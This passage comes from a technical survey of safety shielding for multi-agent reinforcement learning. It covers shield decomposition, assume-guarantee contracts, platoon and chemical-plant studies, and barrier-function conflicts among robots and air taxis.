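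Fixed borders also delay agents when there is no danger. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces them with shields that follow the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next few steps. When agents come close to one another, their shields merge into one that monitors the whole group. The merged shield splits again when they move apart.

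These shields must be ready within moments, so Xiao and colleagues solve a shorter game that requires safety only for a fixed number of steps. They argue that the agents still stay safe at every step because each shield is recomputed before it expires. Brorholt and colleagues disagree. The robot 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, for example, is already outside the recoverable set, but it passes a half-second look-ahead because it would crash later than that. The guarantee would hold if the look-ahead were always long enough to cover a full stop, or if every plan had to end in a state from which the agents can stay safe indefinitely.

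In simulations with known dynamics, agents with dynamic shields had no collisions in groups of 4, 8 or 12. Learners that only received penalties collided more often as the group grew. In one task, their average rose from 1.3 collisions with 4 agents to 38.2 with 12. The agents in these tests could brake hard, which makes a short look-ahead less dangerous. In a further test, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake and made the system learn its own model of the dynamics. With eight agents, the safety rate per step fell below 100% but stayed above 90%.

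Merging can also bring back the original problem. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that when all the agents gather, all the shields merge into a single joint shield. They did not analyse how long the computation takes. It is slowest when the agents are close together, which is also when they have the least time to wait for it.

### What independent permissions lose

Suppose now that computing costs nothing and only the network is missing. Each agent gets a local shield, which restricts that agent using only what it can observe. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a very small example in which this loses something. It has two agents with two actions each, and only one of the four combinations is unsafe. One can picture two robots on either side of a doorway that is wide enough for one,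 where action 0 means waiting and action 1 means going:

| | Robot 2 waits (0) | Robot 2 goes (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits (0) | safe | safe |
| Robot 1 goes (1) | safe, best for the team | collision |

A joint shield forbids only (1,1) and leaves the best choice, (1,0), available. Local shields cannot do this if each one permits only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does. Going is unsafe for either robot if the other might go, so both shields permit only waiting, which rules out (1,0). The robots avoid collisions but deadlock, because neither ever goes through the door. More computing power would not help, because each local shield already correctly identifies which actions are safe whatever the other robot does.

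A joint shield can be split into local shields without loss only if the set of safe joint actions is a product. This means each agent has a list of permitted actions, and the safe joint actions are exactly the combinations that take one action from each list. In the table, a product is a rectangle, formed by choosing some rows and some columns and taking every cell where they cross. The three safe cells form an L, so they are not a product. A quick test is to swap one agent's action between two safe joint actions, which in a product always gives another safe joint action. Here (1,0) and (0,1) are both safe, but combining Robot 1's action from the first with Robot 2's action from the second gives (1,1), which is unsafe.

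If the safe set is not a product, local shields can permit only a rectangle of joint actions inside it. The doorway has two rectangles of two cells each. One lets Robot 1 wait or go while Robot 2 always waits, and the other reverses the roles. If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait, which leaves only (0,0), the cell that the two rectangles share.

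How much a split loses depends on how tightly the agents are coupled. Robots in an open field, too far apart to collide in one step, can safely take any combination of moves, so splitting loses nothing. If ten robots wait at the same doorway and at most one may go, there are 11 safe joint actions, and the largest rectangle contains two of them. Melcer and colleagues mention a harsher rule, that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 joint actions satisfy this rule, but the largest rectangle contains only one, because any agent with a choice could make the number odd.

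### Splitting a joint shield step by step

Melcer and colleagues' method looks for a large rectangle in every state of a joint shield. It starts from an arbitrary safe joint action and tries to add actions to each agent's list. Before adding an action, it checks every combination that the addition would make possible, and it rejects the action if any of them is unsafe.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (0,0) at the doorway. It first checks whether Robot 1 can be allowed to go. This adds only (1,0), so it accepts the action. It then checks the same action for Robot 2, which would add (0,1) and (1,1), and rejects it because (1,1) is a collision. Robot 1 can now wait or go, Robot 2 must wait, and the shield permits the optimum again. Had the algorithm checked Robot 2 first, Robot 2 would have been the one free to wait or go, and the shield would have blocked (1,0). Melcer and colleagues describe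 the result as giving one agent the right of way. The algorithm does not use the reward, so it may not give the right of way to the robot that needs it.

Shields often have to store information about the past, such as which valves are open, so local shields must also keep that information consistent without exchanging messages. Suppose each agent controls a valve and can see the flow through all the valves but not their settings. If water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, an agent that sees no flow cannot tell whether the valve is closed. The algorithm therefore also rejects any action that would leave some agent unsure which state the shield is in.

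In tests with two agents and five moves each, splitting the shield ruled out few additional joint actions on average. The joint shield for the grid maps allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions in an average state, and the local shields allowed 22.07. In the task with momentum, the figures were 21.67 and 20.81. The local shields were more restrictive when the agents were near each other, so the average understates the loss where the shield matters most. Neither kind of shield allowed any violations, and neither consistently led to higher reward.

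In one version of the momentum task, where the agents could see positions but not speeds, learners with local shields scored higher than those with a joint shield, at 82.8 against 70.9. A later paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), suggests a reason for such results. A joint shield may permit an action at one moment and forbid it the next because of something the learner cannot see, so the environment looks unstable to it. A local shield's decisions depend only on what its own agent observes.

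Splitting the shield took less than 30 seconds, and the running time is proportional to the size of the joint shield. The method removes the network but not the exponential growth, because the joint shield must still be computed before it can be split. Any error in the model also carries over to the split shields. Even for tasks with only two agents, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before they had accurate ones.

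Melcer, Amato and Tripakis avoid the joint shield in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their system trains a neural network for each agent to score its individual actions, and permits those that score above a threshold. Ten robots with five moves each need 50 scores per step, while a joint table would list 9,765,625 joint actions. Training pushes the networks towards permitting actions that are safe in every combination, and the design ensures that each agent always has at least one permitted action. This greatly reduces violations but does not guarantee that there will be none. The method also assumes that a safe action exists in every state, so it does not cover a robot that is already moving too fast to stop.

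### When agents see different things

The 2022 algorithm assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information. If they do not, the problem is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can always find local shields when they exist and correctly report when none exist. In the 2024 paper, Melcer and colleagues show how a reasonable choice in one state can ruin another.

Suppose two agents must choose the same action in situation A and opposite actions in situation B, and only Agent 1 can tell the situations apart. If the designer fixes Agent 1's action at 0, Agent 2 must choose 0 in A and 1 in B, which it cannot do reliably because it doesn't know which situation it is in. If the designer fixes Agent 2's action at 0, Agent 1 can match it in A and differ from it in B. Both arrangements use the largest possible rectangle in each situation, but only the second works.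 The designer therefore has to choose the rectangles for all states together, and the number of ways to do so grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues make this choice with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

They tested the result on agents that could see only adjacent squares and had to move at every step. Each agent had a flashlight that showed the other agent up to five squares away for one step and then needed time to recharge. Earlier methods found no local shields for this task. The new shields prevented every violation, but on a 6-by-6 grid they cost reward, and the cost grew as the agents spent more time in the dark:

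| Steps to recharge | Joint shield | Local shields | Local shields with one step of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.7 | 65.4 | 74.9 |
| 5 | 81.6 | −20.6 | 56.0 |
| 6 | 76.9 | −23.8 | 30.0 |

Memory helps because an agent that has just seen another agent knows roughly where that agent can be one step later. On a 10-by-10 grid, the local shields with memory scored higher than the joint shield, although the joint shield's results varied widely between runs.

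### Communication, caution or prior agreement

Designers of shields for closely coupled agents have to choose between letting the agents communicate, making them more cautious, and deciding in advance which will give way. In the doorway example, communication keeps all three safe joint actions available, because the robots can decide on the spot who goes. But the communication link has to be fast enough, and a joint shield that relies on it still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

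A local shield that assumes nothing about the other agents needs no link to them, but it can make a task impossible. In one test by Adalat and colleagues, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through. The safety specification requires that the runner can always get back until it reaches the goal. Because the other two might walk off their plates, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors entirely. In three of the six test tasks, including this one, no set of independent local shields could satisfy the specification.

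Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how caution increases as agents see less. Their local shields use the largest rectangle they can find and keep track of what each agent has observed. They placed randomly moving agents on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. With the less cautious of their two designs, two agents that could see two cells ahead both reached their targets in 93% of runs. With three agents, the success rate fell to 53%, and to 26% when they could see only one cell ahead. No shielded agents collided, but in 41% of the runs with three agents and one cell of vision, the shield became infeasible, meaning it could not offer any action as safe. The more cautious design never ran out of actions, mainly because it often made the agents stand still, and all three agents reached their targets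 in less than 1% of runs.

Agents that agree on a plan in advance can stay safe without seeing or communicating with each other. Yang and Yoshida also describe two robots that cannot see their surroundings. Their observations never change, so no rule based on the current observation can keep them apart. Instead, the designer writes a script of safe positions for the pair, and each robot's shield follows it by counting steps. Both robots reach their targets, and a model checker, which calculates probabilities exactly, found a zero chance of collision. The script leaves the robots no freedom to choose their own moves. A right-of-way rule gives them some freedom, and contracts, which specify what each agent assumes and promises, can give them more.

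An agreement protects the robots only while they all follow it. Suppose two suppliers each split the doorway's joint shield correctly, but one gives the right of way to Robot 1 and the other to Robot 2. If Robot 1 carries the first supplier's shield and Robot 2 carries the second's, each shield permits its robot to go, and the robots can collide.

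## How contracts let separate shields rely on one another

The two suppliers could have found that collision before either robot moved by writing contracts, which state what a component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Comparing the two contracts would have shown that Robot 1's shield assumes Robot 2 waits and that Robot 2's shield does not guarantee this.

Computer scientists call this way of combining contracts into a proof assume-guarantee reasoning. They write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "component C guarantees G, provided A holds". If both robots carry the first supplier's shields, the proof for the doorway takes two lines:

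⟨no assumption⟩ Robot 2 ⟨Robot 2 always waits⟩

⟨Robot 2 always waits⟩ Robot 1 ⟨no collision⟩

The guarantee in the first line is the assumption in the second, so the robots never collide, whatever their learners propose.

Contracts also keep the proof small, because each line concerns only one component. But someone has to find the right intermediate promises, and Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that this can be difficult.

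### Promises that go round in a circle

The doorway proof can start from Robot 2's promise because that promise depends on nobody else. Suppose instead that two cars each promise to keep to the speed limit if the other does. If both cars speed, neither has broken its promise, because neither promise's condition was met.

*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with traffic lights at nine crossings. Each controller has to keep its own queue short if the neighbouring crossings keep theirs short. When every crossing is congested, every assumption is false, so every controller meets its contract even though the network is jammed.

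Only some circular promises work. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, illustrate the difference with two processes that copy each other. One keeps setting c to the value of d, the other keeps setting d to the value of c, and both values start at 0. Suppose each process promises that its value will always be 0 if the other's always is. Both promises are true, and both values stay at 0. Now suppose each promises that its value will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is. These promises are also true, but neither value ever becomes 1.

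A process can break "always 0" only at a particular moment, so one of the two would have to break it first, while the other was still keeping its promise. There is no particular moment at which a process breaks "eventually 1", because it can put off the 1 forever. Abadi and Lamport call a property a safety property if it can become false only at some instant. Safety specifications for shields are safety properties because they state what must never happen. A promise to clear the doorway within ten seconds is also a safety property, but a promise to clear it eventually is not.

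The wording of a contract matters even for safety properties. A component can satisfy the plain form "if A, then G" even if it breaks G first, as long as A fails later. Abadi and Lamport used this form in earlier work, then replaced it with a stricter one, in which G must stay true at least one step longer than A. Under the stricter form, each car must keep to the limit now if the other has done so at every earlier moment. If both cars start within the limit, neither can be the first to break it, so both keep to it indefinitely.

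The other remedy is to put the components in order and let each rely only on those before it. Namjoshi and Trefler show how to turn a circular proof into an ordered one and back. But their argument that an ordered proof always exists uses promises that describe the earlier components completely, and such promises would save no work. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) avoids choosing an order by writing the time into each promise.

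### A platoon of cars

Brorholt and colleagues applied ordered contracts to shields. Their main example is a platoon, or line of cars, with car 1 at the back. Learners drive every car except the front one, which the environment controls. Once a second, each learner chooses to brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 m. If two cars touch, they are damaged and stop.

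No local shield can guarantee that car 2 keeps a safe distance from car 3. Car 1 may hit car 2 from behind whatever car 2 does, and a damaged car 2 can no longer control its distance to car 3. Letting car 2 see the gap behind it does not help, because car 2 still cannot stop car 1 from hitting it.

Human drivers assume that the car behind will not hit them, and Brorholt and colleagues make the same assumption. Car 1 has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap without assuming anything about a follower. Car 2's shield relies on car 1's guarantee, car 3's shield relies on car 2's, and so on towards the front.

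To compute an agent's shield, the method removes from the model every move that the earlier agents' guarantees rule out. It then reduces the model to the variables this agent can see and solves the usual safety game. In the reduced model, an observation counts as safe only if every full state that could produce it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if every agent in the order has such a shield, and the shields are compatible, the shields together enforce the specification for the whole group. The agents do not need to communicate while running.

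A joint shield for ten cars would track ten speeds and nine gaps, while each local shield tracks three numbers. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for only three cars and stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. To get a joint shield at all, they reduced the largest permitted gap from 200 m to 50 m. On this smaller problem, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds.

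With the full range of gaps, a local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute. The cars are identical, so the same shield served all nine learners in a ten-car platoon. Adding cars of the same type would not increase the computing time, but a platoon of different vehicles would need a separate computation for each type.

The proof depends on nobody following car 1. If an ordinary driver joins the back of the platoon, car 1 is in the position that car 2 was in. Car 1 then has no shield unless the designers assume that this driver will not hit it.

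### Training the cars one at a time

The guarantees also make training easier. An agent depends on another if the other's choices can change what it observes. Without shields, each car depends on the cars ahead and behind, because a rear-end collision would stop it. Shields prevent such collisions, so each car depends only on the cars ahead.

Brorholt and colleagues use this in a procedure they call cascading learning. They train the learner just behind the front car first and then work backwards, so each new learner follows cars that have finished training. The safety proof goes in the opposite order, starting with the last car. Later learners cannot affect earlier ones, so each learner's observations have the same distribution in training as in use. The procedure does not work if the dependencies form a loop.

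Each learner minimises only its own cost function, so the platoon's total cost may not be the lowest possible. If every learner finds a unique optimum, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning no change can improve the outcome for one car without worsening it for another.

In the test, each learner was trained to minimize the sum of its gaps to the car ahead over 100 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues compared cascading learning with a single central learner and with MAPPO, a leading algorithm for training several agents together. The MAPPO agents had no shield and instead received a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state.

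| Method | Shielded | Total cost for ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of permitted actions | Yes | 71,871 |
| One central learner | Yes | Slightly below random |
| Cascading learning, best result | Yes | 26,435 |
| MAPPO, best result | No | 16,854 |

The best cascading result corresponds to an average gap of about 29 m, and the best MAPPO result to 19 m or less. The MAPPO cars kept this smaller gap at the risk of a crash. Many MAPPO policies still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mainly because of penalties. A significant number of violations also remained, whereas the shielded cars had none. In this test, the guarantee reduced performance somewhat compared with the luckiest unshielded run, but it made good results much more reliable.

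### A chemical plant

The second study has a more complicated network of dependencies. Ten production units feed one another and supply two consumers. Each agent sees a shared clock and the volume in its own tank, and every half second it opens or closes its three inlets. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the tanks of units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must not run dry.

Unit 9 cannot ensure this alone, because its single outside provider delivers less than its consumer may draw. The designers therefore required every unit to guarantee that it would not run dry. Units 1 to 3 can meet this guarantee without relying on other units, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to the consumers. The ten agents needed only two types of shield, which took less than a second to compute.

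Training again ran in the opposite direction, starting with unit 10. The cost here was the price of material from outside providers. Cascading learning was safe and also reached the lowest cost in this study, 172, compared with 292 for the shielded central learner and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

In both studies, people supplied the promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them an art, although they consider it reasonably simple in their examples. Automating the search is harder than in ordinary verification, where the components already exist, because here neither the promises nor the agents exist when the search begins. Brorholt and colleagues suggest some form of trial and error.

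A promise has to be strong enough for other agents to rely on, but it also restricts the agent that makes it. For example, the plant's original specification allowed units 1 to 8 to run dry, but the contracts forbid this even when no downstream unit needs their material.

### Certifying all the promises at once

Some groups have no suitable order. Suppose three robots fill a circular track of three cells, and any crash disables the robots involved. They can circulate safely if each drives forward one cell at every step. The first robot in any order would have to promise this without relying on the others, but it can't, because it cannot drive after a crash. The circular form works here. Each robot can drive forward as long as all three have done so at every earlier step, so none can be the first to fail.

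In Adalat and colleagues' approach to such cases, each agent makes one promise and may assume that all the others keep theirs. An algorithm then certifies or rejects the whole set of promises together.

The algorithm first turns each promise into an automaton that moves to a bad state when the agent breaks the promise. It combines these automata with the model of the environment, so a combined state describes where everything is and how each promise stands. It then searches backwards, much as it would for a synthesised shield:

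1. It removes every combined state in which an agent has already broken its promise.
2. In each remaining state, it looks for a rectangle of joint actions, with one list per agent, in which every combination leads to a remaining state, whatever the environment does.
3. It removes any state that has no such rectangle. This may spoil rectangles elsewhere, so it repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes.

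The remaining states form the greatest fixed point, which is the largest set of states from which the agents can keep all their promises forever while each chooses from its own list.

A set of promises passes if and only if the promises together imply the safety specification and the starting state lies in the fixed point. The second condition rules out the problem with the speeding cars, because no state with a broken promise can be in the fixed point.

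Adalat and colleagues prove that a certified set is sound. If the agents begin in the starting state and each chooses only from its own list, the system never leaves the fixed point, so every promise holds, and so does the specification. The proof is by induction over time, like the proof that the robot never hits the wall. No agent needs to know what the others are choosing. However, each must be able to work out its own list from what it has observed and the promises in force, so the observation condition still applies to every agent.

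### Choosing among certified promises

A certified set of promises can still be useless, for example if both robots at the doorway promise to wait. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified sets before training begins. They prove that the library preserves the best safe team behaviour if at least one set permits that behaviour in every state the behaviour leads to. If the best outcome is for Robot 1 to go through, a library that contains only the promise "Robot 1 always waits" fails this condition, but adding a set with the promise "Robot 2 always waits" can satisfy it.

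The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best set. A selection program tries each certified set for a block of five or ten episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task. It records the team's average reward and favours sets that have done well recently. In most of the tests, it also gives a bonus to sets it has rarely tried. The agents keep learning throughout, so a set that did badly early may do better later.

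The agents may switch to a different set only between episodes, because every agent starts an episode in a state that the new set covers. During an episode, it may be too late to keep the new promises, for example if Robot 1 is halfway through the doorway when Robot 2 gets the right of way. The agents have to switch together, so they need to communicate between episodes, though not during them. A warehouse fleet that runs without a break has no natural episodes, so its operators would have to bring the robots into a state that the new set covers before switching.

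Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks:

| Task | Learning agents | Sets considered | Sets certified | Can independent local shields meet the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Train routing | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Foraging for food | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Routing on a grid | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | No |
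| Pressure plates | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |

In the warehouse, a robot without a load must not keep blocking one that is carrying a requested shelf. Neither robot can guarantee this alone, because whether the blocking continues can depend on what both robots do in the same step. On the routing grid, each agent has a reserved route but cannot force the other agent to stay off it.

Contracts solve the pressure-plate task as well. The two agents that hold the doors open promise not to leave their plates until the runner has reached the goal. The runner promises to always have a way back until then. Its shield can now let it go through the doors.

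On tasks where independent local shields were possible, learners with contracts earned higher rewards than learners with those shields, and came close to a central learner with a joint shield. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences in reward are weak evidence. The safety guarantee does not depend on the number of runs because it comes from the proof.

### Why the computation still grows

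Training with contracts took between 0.50 and 1.04 hours per run, about the same as training with ordinary local shields. These times exclude building the library, and Adalat and colleagues do not report how long that took. The tests therefore do not show how much computation certification requires, or how quickly that amount grows with more agents.

The method gives reason to expect a steep rise, because the combined model contains the state of the whole environment and one automaton for each agent. On the 10-by-10 grid, ten robots have 10²⁰ joint positions. If each promise needs an automaton with two states besides the bad one, the automata multiply that number by 1,024.

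The number of possible sets of promises also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 64 candidate promises for each agent, there are 4,096 sets for two agents and about 10¹⁸ for ten. Adalat and colleagues limit how many sets the program searches, but this may exclude the set that permits the best behaviour. Their model of the environment includes only what matters for safety, but if that includes every robot's position, the model still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

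Their car platoon has three cars, a top speed of 2 and a maximum gap of 20. Brorholt and colleagues handled ten cars with speeds of up to 20 m/s and gaps of up to 200 m, because their method could solve a small game for each type of agent. Certifying all the promises at once allows kinds of cooperation that certifying them in order rules out, but it again requires computing over the joint state.

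### Promises that hold with some probability

Kazemi and colleagues use contracts to train the controllers themselves. Each learner plays a game against an opponent that controls its neighbours and can make them behave as badly as their guarantees allow. The game gives a lower bound on the probability that the learner meets its own guarantee.

Multiplying the bounds for all the components gives a lower bound for the whole system. Kazemi and colleagues prove this for two components and say the proof extends to larger networks. If each crossing has a bound of 99%, the bound for the network is about 91% with nine crossings and about 37% with 100. The guarantee becomes weaker as the network grows, although the real probability may be much higher.

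While running, each controller also needs some information about its neighbours. At the crossings, this is whether a neighbouring queue has fewer than 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or more than 20. That is much less information than a joint shield needs, and sensors or a simple message could supply it. Controllers can run without it, but the bound is then weaker.

In one test, each of the nine crossings had to keep its queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps. The crossings are alike, so Kazemi and colleagues trained one controller in 100 minutes on a laptop and used it at all nine. In another test, each of 16 rooms in a ring had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees and at some point reach a narrower range. Each room exchanges heat with both neighbours, so the ring has no natural first room. Training with a group of three rooms took ten minutes and produced a controller for all 16.

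This method has no separate component that blocks unsafe actions. The probability applies only to one trained controller, so anyone who retrains that controller has to estimate the probability again. A shield would make the new estimate unnecessary.

### Contracts between the parts of one machine

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses contracts between simplex architectures inside a single rover. One component plans the mission by choosing the next target, and another navigates to it. The rover must never run out of power, but it has no map of the charging stations or obstacles.

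The planner's baseline controller sends the rover back to the last charging station it passed. Whether the battery lasts depends on how the navigation component drives. Navigation has a baseline controller that retraces the outward path, and its contract guarantees that the return will use no more energy than the outward trip plus a small margin for errors. Navigation's advanced controller does not provide this guarantee.

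The planner can use this promise to decide when to turn back, without any details of how navigation works. The battery must always hold enough energy for one more planning period at full power, the drive back from wherever that leads, a half turn, and the return to the station. In a simulation with a 100-unit battery, the first three needed about 5.6 units. The rover turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07. The simulation assumed no errors in steering or measurement, so a real rover would need a larger margin.

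The guarantee holds only while navigation is using its baseline controller, so when the planner switches to its own baseline, it has to make navigation switch as well. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching and implement it with a direct signal between the two decision modules. Without contracts, a central module would have to analyse all 2ⁿ combinations of advanced and baseline controllers for n components.

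Phan and colleagues' proof rule is ordered, because only one of the two components makes assumptions about the other. Information still flows in both directions, so the design delays one signal by a clock tick to break the loop. Inside one rover, the components share a clock and can read each other's values immediately. Separate robots would have to send the switching signal over a network, where it could arrive late or not at all. Phan and colleagues leave squadrons of aircraft to future work.

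### What moves to design time

All four methods avoid having a central shield approve every joint action. They differ in what the components still have to know while running and in how much work the designers do beforehand:

| Method | Information needed while running | Work before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered contracts | Each agent's own observations | Choose the promises and their order, then solve a small game for each type of agent |
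| Promises certified together | Each agent's own observations, and agreement between episodes on the set in force | Search for sets of promises and check each one on the joint model |
| Assume-guarantee reinforcement learning | Each agent's own state and a rough description of its neighbours' states | Choose the promises and train against worst-case neighbours |
| Component-based simplex | Shared values and switching signals between components | Choose the promises and verify the baseline controllers |

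Ordered contracts have the best evidence so far for large groups of similar agents, as long as a suitable order exists and somebody can find the promises. Certifying promises together suits small groups whose members need to rely on one another in both directions.

Contracts also make each agent's guarantee depend on other agents. If car 1's brakes are weaker than in its model, car 1 may hit car 2. Car 2's guarantee then fails, even though car 2's brakes, sensors and shield work as designed. In the ten-car platoon, the guarantee for the learner nearest the front depends on the models, sensors and shields of the eight learners behind it.

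## Why barrier constraints conflict when several agents meet

Cars in a platoon keep the same neighbours in the same order, so their designers can decide in advance which car relies on which. Designers can't do this for robots crossing an open floor, because nobody can list beforehand which combinations of robots will meet. Engineers usually give each pair of robots one constraint, derived from a control barrier function (CBF) for the margin between them, and make both robots help to satisfy it. This needs neither a joint shield nor an agreed order. But a robot with several neighbours has to satisfy several constraints with a single movement, and sometimes no movement satisfies them all.

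### One constraint for each pair

Suppose two robots drive towards each other, and each can brake at up to a. If both brake fully, their closing speed falls at a rate of 2a, so the gap shrinks by (closing speed)²/(4a) before it stops shrinking. The pair can stay safe if

gap − (closing speed)²/(4a) ≥ minimum distance

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies this constraint to a simulated flock. In the paper's units, a is 5, the minimum distance is 2 and the top speed is 2.5. Two agents that meet head-on at top speed close at a speed of 5. They need a distance of 25/20, or 1.25, to stop approaching each other, so they must start braking when the gap is at least 3.25. Each agent senses others up to 4 away, so they have 0.15 seconds between first detection and the last moment to brake.

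The Distributed Simplex design gives every agent its own simplex architecture. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the worst possible accelerations could use up the margin to any neighbour before the next check. The baseline controller is designed to increase the agent's margins as fast as possible, with the most weight on the smallest ones. The module switches back once every margin is several times larger than the most that one step could use up.

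A pair's constraint limits the two agents' accelerations together. Suppose their closing speed must fall at a rate of at least 6. A central controller could have one agent contribute 5 and the other 1. Distributed Simplex has no central controller, so it halves the constraint, and each agent must contribute at least 3. The pair is then safe without exchanging messages, but can no longer use the combination of 5 and 1. Designers lose safe combinations in the same way when they split a joint shield into separate lists of permitted actions.

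Mehmood and colleagues tested Distributed Simplex on 15 agents with standard flocking rules: keep away from close neighbours, move towards the centre of the group, and match its velocity. With the rules alone, agents repeatedly came too close to each other before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With Distributed Simplex and the same starting positions, they never came too close, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The baseline controllers ran 2.47% of the time on average, so they hardly interfered with the flock.

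Mehmood and colleagues also prove a safety theorem. If every pair starts in a recoverable state, and every agent running its baseline chooses an acceleration that satisfies its half of every constraint, then every pair remains recoverable at every later check. The proof assumes feasibility, meaning that such an acceleration always exists. The baseline controller picks the best acceleration from the allowed set, so it has no output if that set is empty. A valid CBF can establish feasibility for a single robot, but this proof does not establish it for several agents. The successful run is evidence from only one case, in which 15 agents started spread over a 20-by-20 area.

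### Three robots on a line

A small example shows how the allowed set can become empty. Robots A, B and C face the same direction along a line, with A at the back. A moves forward at 4 m/s, B moves forward at 2 m/s, and C is standing still. Each can brake or accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and two robots collide if their centres come within 2 m of each other.

| Pair | Distance now | Closing speed | Distance needed |
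|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 + 1 = 3 m |
| B and C | 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 + 1 = 3 m |
| A and C | 6 m | 4 m/s | 2 + 4 = 6 m |

Every pair satisfies its constraint with no margin, so both members of each pair must accelerate apart as hard as they can. B must accelerate by at least +1 m/s² to avoid A and by at most −1 m/s² to avoid C, and no acceleration meets both requirements.

Dividing the work differently would not help. If A brakes fully and C accelerates fully, then two seconds later they are moving at the same speed, 2 m apart, with B somewhere between them. B needs 2 m on each side, so it has already hit at least one of them. The constraint for A and C keeps those two robots apart but does not leave enough room for B between them.

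Each pair of robots has its own safe set, the states from which those two could avoid each other forever if they were alone. The overlap of these sets is not always safe for the whole group, because it can contain states from which some collision is unavoidable. Engineers call such a state a leaky corner. The term comes from reachability analysis, a method for computing the states from which a system can be kept safe.

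*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with simulated air taxis. Two aircraft with pairwise CBF shields avoided each other and reached their goals. The researchers then added a third aircraft, with every pair starting inside its safe set. All three tried to avoid a collision but still came closer than the required separation.

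Designers could remove the leaky corners by computing the safe set for all the aircraft together, but the computation would then grow exponentially with the number of aircraft, as it does for the joint shield. Choi and colleagues computed the safe set for two air taxis in less than an hour on a graphics processor, using five variables for relative position, relative heading and the two speeds. A third aircraft adds four more variables. With 50 values for each variable, the number of grid points rises from about 300 million to 2 × 10¹⁵. Finding the leaky corners without repeating the whole computation is an open problem.

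### Keeping encounters to two at a time

Choi and colleagues try to keep aircraft out of these corners by making encounters with several others at once rare. They define a conflict range, the distance beyond which another aircraft could not force a collision. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet (670 m) apart, the range is 4,600 feet (1,400 m). If at most one other aircraft is inside an air taxi's conflict range, the two can cooperate to avoid each other, and the other aircraft can stay clear whatever the air taxi does.

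Their design has three layers. The top layer is a learner that plans the route. It trains without a shield for the first half of training and with one for the second half. It receives a penalty when two or more aircraft are inside its conflict range and approaching, but not when only one is. The middle layer picks the neighbour with the smallest safety margin, and the bottom layer adjusts the learner's command with a CBF for that neighbour alone.

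In a drone simulation, the researchers trained learners in groups of four and tested them in groups of eight, which started in a line and had to swap into a different order. The layered design had no near-collisions. Drones were too close in 8.8% of the recorded data with a standard hand-built CBF, and in 9.1% with a method that learns its barrier function without a model of the drones. The researchers also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. The layered design finished in 12.95 seconds. When the learner had trained without the shield, the flight took 25.29 seconds, because the shield kept one drone away from its first waypoint while others were passing through and the drone had to go round again.

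Air taxis are harder to protect because they cannot stop. In the simulation, they had to fly at 60 knots or more and could decelerate at no more than 1 m/s². Choi and colleagues based the traffic on forecasts of peak demand around San Francisco. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single corridor, and in the other, 16 flew along two crossing corridors. A near-collision here means a separation of less than 1,500 feet (460 m), and the table gives near-collisions as a share of the recorded data.

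| How the learner trained | Merging: mean travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: mean travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Shield, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Shield and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full design cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. It more than halved near-collisions in the merging traffic, but at the crossing it did barely better than the learner trained without safety measures. It never eliminated near-collisions. The learner tends to avoid crowded encounters, but nothing forces it to. Even when an air taxi has at most one neighbour in range, the manoeuvres of other aircraft may interfere with one another. Choi and colleagues state that their formal guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft.

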